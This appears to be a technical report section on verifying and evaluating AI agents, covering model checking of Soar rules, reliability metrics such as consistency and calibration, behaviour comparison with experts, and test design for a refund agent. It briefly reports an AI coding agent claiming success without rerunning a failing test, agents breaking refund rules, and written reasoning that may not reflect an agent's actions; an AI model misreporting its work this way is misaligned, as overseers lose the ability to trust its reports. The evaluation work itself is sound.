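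Soar has no model checker of its own, so researchers wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of an existing checker, nuXmv. For example, one Soar rule proposes takeoff if the agent is in its takeoff state, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. The translation turns those conditions into a branch that sets the next operator to "takeoff". One property the researchers verified is that the agent doesn't change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

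They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario, which took between 6 and 67 execution steps, and 26 on the landing scenario, which took between 44 and 140. They don't report how many states the checker covered or how long it ran, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work on a much larger agent.

Verification and simulation found nine errors. Five were in the agent's design. One rule covered throttle settings below 0.9 and another covered those above, but neither covered exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. The four-rule thermostat had a similar but harmless gap at exactly 70°. In another case, the agent recommended switching sensors without checking that the new one was reliable. Two of the remaining errors were in the stated requirements, one for the agent and one for the pilot.

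The last two were in the translation. In one of them, the translator had given a variable the wrong type, so the checker "proved" properties that were false. A developer should therefore include a few properties known to be false and make sure that the checker rejects them.

The translation also simplifies Soar by allowing only two levels of priority between operators, so it can't represent all the preferences Soar uses to choose between them. The checker needed a rough description of the aircraft. Without one, it produced counterexamples such as the aircraft staying on the ground at full throttle. Part of the proof assumes that the pilot answers every warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave for later work the case where the pilot is too busy to answer, which is when a copilot matters most.

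### Large state spaces and learned rules

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. A program that checked a million states a second would take about a second to check every state for 20 facts, nearly 13 days for 40, and over 36,000 years for 60. Tools such as nuXmv avoid much of this work by using formulas that each describe many states at once, but this isn't guaranteed to be enough for a given agent.

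Developers can also reduce the number of states by checking components separately or leaving out detail. Two robots with 1,000 states each may have a million joint states, but checking each robot alone covers only 2,000 in total. Dennis and colleagues combined the separate results by assuming that messages between the robots arrive. The refund example left out detail by replacing every possible amount with the single fact "over $200". This made the check easy, but it meant the check could not detect someone splitting a large claim into two small ones.

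Learning weakens a proof in another way, because the proof covers only the rules the agent had at the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues verified an agent that doesn't learn and left learning agents to future work. If chunking gives a refund agent a new rule that proposes payment under different conditions, the old result no longer applies to the agent as a whole. The harness could hold back each new rule until the checker has approved the enlarged set. Checking 16 states takes no noticeable time, but repeating the check for a large agent that learns every few minutes may be impractical.

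It is better to prove the property of something that learning can't change, such as a fixed prohibition in Soar or a governor outside a language model. The company can then retrain or replace the model without repeating the proof, because the proof holds whatever the model proposes. If anyone edits the governor, the company has to repeat the proof.

A proof like this doesn't show how well the agent uses what it knows. Every payment the refund agent makes could satisfy the approval rule even if the agent never consults the hotel occupancy records available to it, or has policies on both duplicates and cancellations and applies the wrong one. A company that wants to trust the agent's decisions, and not just the limits on them, needs to know when the agent looks for more evidence and how it chooses between policies. Some of this is in rules that a checker can examine if the agent is a belief-desire-intention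 program or runs on Soar, but with a language model the company can learn about it only by watching what the agent does across many cases.

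## Measuring whether the agent behaves reliably

Suppose the travel company tests two versions of its refund agent on ten cases, running each case five times. The first version gets eight cases right in every run and the other two wrong in every run. The second gets each of the ten cases right in four runs out of five. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first is much easier to work with. If the two cases it fails both involve foreign currencies, staff can take over all such cases and leave the rest to the agent. The second version could fail on anything, so staff would have to check all its work.

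*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops measures that distinguish such agents. The paper groups the measures under four headings taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, robustness is whether it copes with small changes in conditions, and predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how serious the results are.

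If *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent passes task *t*, then

outcome consistency = average of (2*p*ₜ − 1)² over all tasks

For the first version of the refund agent, *p*ₜ is always 1 or 0, and both values give a consistency of 1. For the second, *p*ₜ is always 0.8, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so consistency means little without the success rate.

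Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an independent 80% chance of passing each run would pass some tasks all five times by luck, and its consistency score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

Another common measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent passes the same task *k* times in a row. If it has passed *c* runs out of *n*, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 8 runs out of 10, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. It treats this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With ten runs and *k* = 8, the estimate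 can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so it is best to keep *k* well below the number of runs.

### The Princeton procedure

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the results include only the other 26.

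| Test | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ran each task five times | Consistency of outcomes, actions and costs |
| Reworded instructions | Had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations | Success compared with the original wording |
| Injected faults | Introduced timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls with a probability of 20% | Success compared with fault-free runs |
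| Altered tool formats | Renamed fields and changed, say, 14:00 to 2:00 PM | Success compared with the usual formats |
| Stated confidence | Asked the agent after each task how sure it was, from 0 to 100 | How well confidence matched success |
| Rule violations | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the record of each run | Frequency and severity of violations |

Each robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, with a maximum of 1. If rewording cuts success from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

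The fault test may have exposed agents to errors on far fewer than 20% of their calls. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran that way, agents met an error on only about 2% of their calls.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions in each pair of runs using two measures. The first uses only how often each type of action occurs. The second counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. Suppose the refund agent checks the identity, looks up the booking, asks for approval and pays, but in another run looks up the booking first. The two runs match perfectly on the first measure, but the second gives a difference of 0.5. The order matters here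 because company policy requires the identity check first. For creative work, where variety may be welcome, the researchers suggest leaving these measures out.

The safety score is

safety = 1 − *v* × *s*

where *v* is the share of tasks with a violation and *s* is the average severity of those violations, from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits grave violations in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits minor violations in 8%. A company would probably not consider them equal, so it should look at *v* and *s* separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other measures could hide a rare disaster.

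### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence can be useful in two ways. The agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into groups by stated confidence. If group *b* contains *n*ᵦ of the *N* tasks, then

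calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |success rate in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two. With confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and an outcome *y* of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the researchers' version is

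Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose two refund agents each get 80% of cases right. One reports 80% confidence every time. The other reports 95% confidence on every case it gets right and 30% on every case it gets wrong.

| Measure | Always claims 80% | Claims 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which cases to check. Staff could catch all of the second agent's mistakes by reviewing one case in five. A supervisor therefore needs discrimination more than calibration, and a vendor who reports only calibration omits the more useful measure.

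### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Success rates rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low throughout, even for the best models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled faults and altered formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent to quite different websites. τ-bench offers few valid actions, so a misreading does less damage there.

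Calibration improved noticeably in newer models and was best in Claude models, although every model remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved less. It generally got better on τ-bench but stayed much the same or got worse on GAIA. Even the improvement on τ-bench was of little practical use, because for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

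The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a travel company can prevent with a few lines of code in the refund tool.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Different settings may also explain part of the pattern. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with default settings. With only 26 tasks, an 80% success rate on τ-bench could have a margin of error of up to 15 points either way, so small differences between models on that benchmark could be due to chance.

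Other evidence suggests that slow progress on GAIA may not be typical. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed the causes of software faults in the same set of cases three times. Agents running on a model called Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some passes but not in others. With a stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2–7 points, so the stronger model mostly improved consistency on this task. The study's evidence on this point covers only two models and one kind of task, which is too little to overturn the Princeton results.

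Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability are needed because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, and so would not need separate measures.

The study used only one harness for each benchmark, a simple tool-calling loop for τ-bench and a ReAct-style loop for GAIA, so it compares models rather than architectures. This is the more important limitation for anyone choosing a design. A stored intention or a governor might have made the same models much more consistent, or made no difference.

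### Judging the steps as well as the outcome

Agents with similar success rates can also approach a task quite differently. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared 100 models by how likely each would be to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. On ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, they found similarities in behaviour that neither success rates nor model size explained.

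In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose five criteria for judging a whole run. Four correspond to ordinary parts of an agent, and the fifth to a part they consider missing from most current frameworks. For each criterion, an evaluator changes one thing about a task and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change. The last column applies the idea to the refund desk.

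| Criterion | Part of the agent | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow | Lower the amount to $140, which should remove the approval step, then change the hotel's name, which should alter nothing |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | Mention the hotel's credit early on and see whether the agent takes it into account 50 messages later |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Make the payment record contradict the booking record |
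| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Return a timeout, then an "account closed" error, and compare the responses |
| Metacognitive monitoring | A separate monitoring layer | Supply a case that the records can't settle and see whether the agent refers it to staff |

The first test needs both halves because an agent that ignored its input would pass the hotel-name half, and one that reacted to everything would pass the $140 half.

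Upreti and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a coding agent that has to repair a failing test. It correctly changes "<" to "<=" in one line, but the test then fails for a different reason. While working on that, the agent overwrites part of its edit and restores the "<". It then reports success without rerunning the test. An evaluator who looked at each model call separately might find them all reasonable, and one who looked only at the outcome would learn just that the task failed. An evaluator who looked at the whole run would find a lost edit and a missing final check, which need different repairs.

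Nobody has yet run a benchmark based on these criteria, and the agent profiles that Upreti and colleagues give are illustrative estimates. Their main prediction, that agents with equal scores and different profiles will fail in different ways once in use, is still untested. They suggest measuring adaptation by how often an agent tries a different approach after a failure. This score should depend on the type of error, because the right response to a timeout is usually to try the same call again, as the results of ReliabilityBench suggested.

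### Comparing the agent with a human expert

Researchers who build cognitive architectures have long had to judge how an agent works as well as what it achieves. TacAir-Soar, for example, flies simulated military aircraft in training exercises alongside people. It has to fly as an expert pilot would, not just shoot down the enemy, because otherwise trainees learn the wrong lessons.

*Behavior Bounding* (Wallace and Laird, 2003) introduced a method of automatically comparing an agent's behavior with an expert's. A program takes traces of the expert at work, which record the situation, the expert's goals and the action at each moment, and builds a tree of goals, subgoals and actions. If the expert confirms the customer's identity, looks up the booking and asks for approval, the tree at first requires all three steps in that order. When a later trace shows the expert skipping a step or changing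 the order, the program relaxes that requirement. It then builds a tree from the agent's traces and reports where the two trees differ.

*Behavior Bounding* (Wallace, 2009), a longer paper with the same main title, gives detailed results. In a simple game about finding objects, the method detected at least as many errors as direct comparisons of action or goal sequences in six of seven sets of experiments. In a more complex combat game, it missed every error in two of six sets, and in the other four about one in five of the differences it reported was a real error. In another trial, five Soar programmers each looked for two planted faults and found a fault significantly faster when they had the method's report. All these tests used a correct software agent in place of the human expert, so the results don't show how well the method works with the variety of real experts.

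The worst failure came from relaxing the rules too far. Suppose the expert sometimes checks the customer's identity, looks up the booking and then checks the identity again because the customer has changed phones. Identity checks now appear both before and after the look-up, so the program drops the rule about their order. An agent that looks up the booking before any identity check would then pass, although no expert has ever done that. A rule this important should be a separate check in ordinary code.

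The method also requires the agent's goals. A Soar agent can write them to a file as it works. A language-model agent can write down a goal too, but its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, so comparing actions alone is safer.

Experts also differ from one another. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) allow for this when they compare simulated computer users with real ones. They divide the average distance between the agent's actions and people's actions by the average distance between different people's actions. A value of 1 means the agent differs from people about as much as they differ from one another.

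How similar an agent's behaviour looks to a person's depends on the level of detail the evaluator compares. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) found that people and agents differed substantially in their individual mouse and keyboard operations but often used the same methods. For example, opening something made up 36.8% of one agent's methods and 38.4% of sighted users' methods. On the refund desk, it makes more sense to compare steps such as "confirm the identity" than individual clicks. Even then, a difference is only a reason to look more closely, because the agent may have found a better way.

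### A fair test of an architecture

These measures can show whether a cognitive architecture makes an agent more reliable only if a developer also compares the architecture with a good language-model agent.

The first step is to choose a system to compare against. Fan and Lan recommend testing each older mechanism against the closest existing system. For the refund desk, that should be a current harness with permission rules, retries and a stored task list. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, simple harnesses diagnosed faults better than agents that specialists had designed by hand, which is a reason to take the simple option seriously.

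Both agents should use the same model, tools, documents and budget. The budget should be fixed in money or tokens rather than model calls, because an architecture may make many short calls where a harness makes a few long ones. If the architecture costs three times as much per case, the harness should be allowed to spend the same amount, perhaps by proposing several actions and taking a vote. Chi and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, which used the same model as their architecture, GPT-5.4, and made five proposals for each action to roughly match the number of calls. In their headline result, the architecture predicted 59.8% of people's recorded actions and a standard agent predicted 53.7%. The standard agent did not make the extra proposals, so this result can't show how much of the gain came from the architecture. The aim was also to imitate users rather than to do a job reliably.

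The budget also includes developers' time. If one team spends three months writing rules for the architecture, another should spend about as long improving the harness and its prompt. Both teams can practise on the same set of cases, but someone else should write the final test cases and keep them hidden from both teams.

The full comparison then needs several versions:

1. the harness with the same budget as the architecture;
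2. the complete architecture;
3. the architecture without its long-term memory;
4. the architecture without its self-monitoring;
5. the architecture without its governor.

The developer should test every version with the repeated runs, rewordings, faults and altered formats of the Princeton procedure. Measuring only the success rate could lead the developer to discard a valuable part. Without the governor, for example, the agent might close just as many cases correctly but break the approval rule in 2% of them. Pairs of parts that seem likely to interact should also be tested, because Fujikawa and colleagues found that the effects of harness components on behaviour add up only approximately, and less accurately in some environments than in others.

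*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. This prevents a good score on one measure from making up for a bad score on another. An agent that declined every refund and reported zero confidence in every decision could have perfect outcome consistency and calibration while failing every customer with a valid claim. The minimums should also depend on who, if anyone, checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably in one case out of ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its drafts, but it shouldn't pay refunds on its own.

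### How many cases and runs are enough

For two agents with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent cases that each one needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rates to tell apart | Cases per agent |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
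| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 95% and 99% | about 280 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |

Testing both agents on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose the architecture succeeds where the harness fails in 7% of all cases and fails where the harness succeeds in 2%, which raises the success rate from 90% to 95%. About 280 shared cases would be enough to detect that difference.

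Running the same case again is a poor substitute for finding a new one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task, differences between tasks, and uncertainty about the resulting estimate, which a single average mixes together. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then *k* runs of it are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

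independent cases. For the refund agent that always passes the same eight cases, ρ is 1, and five runs reveal no more about its success rate than one. If ρ is 0.5, five runs are worth about 1.7 cases, so 500 runs of 100 cases are worth only about 167. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency, and they guard against luck. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three passes of the coding agent Codex with the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while those of a rival agent ranged from 66% to 71%. A developer who ran each agent once could have concluded that either was better.

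Rare failures take the largest samples to measure. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%, or 500 failures in a month of 50,000 decisions. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. For a rule as simple as the approval limit, checking all 16 states of a governor takes far less work and gives a more certain answer.

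### How such tests mislead

A narrow set of tasks is the most common problem. A refund agent tested only on duplicate bookings may do badly on vouchers or part refunds, and thousands of extra runs on duplicates won't reveal it. Simulated customers also tend to be easier to understand than real ones. The benchmark's reference answers may also be wrong, as they were for many of the airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent. Some agents had looked overconfident because they were sure of correct answers that the benchmark marked as wrong.

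Using a language model as the judge adds errors that are easy to overlook when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of clean runs. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs will appear to do so in 2.9%, and one that breaks it in 0.5% will appear to do so in 2.4%. The measured rates are close even though the first agent breaks the rule twice as often. Code can check amounts, approvals and the order of steps more accurately. Where only a model can judge, such as whether a reply discouraged a customer from pursuing a valid claim, people should review a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs.

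Hand-written rules can also fit the test too closely. Someone who has seen the test cases can write a rule for each, and the agent will pass them all without being better at the job. The risk is greatest when cases come from a few templates, like the 36 used in the trials of the Structured Cognitive Loop. Language models have a similar advantage if test questions appeared in their training data. Upreti and colleagues note that the best coding agents scored at least fifteen points lower on a new version of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, that used held-back tasks and a standard harness for every model.

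Even the choice of measure can favour one design. Counting invented values, for example, will always make System 1 agents look better. A travel company can avoid much of this bias by testing both agents on complaints that arrived after the developers finished work, and by scoring whether each customer got the right amount of money under the company's rules, since that is what it cares about most.
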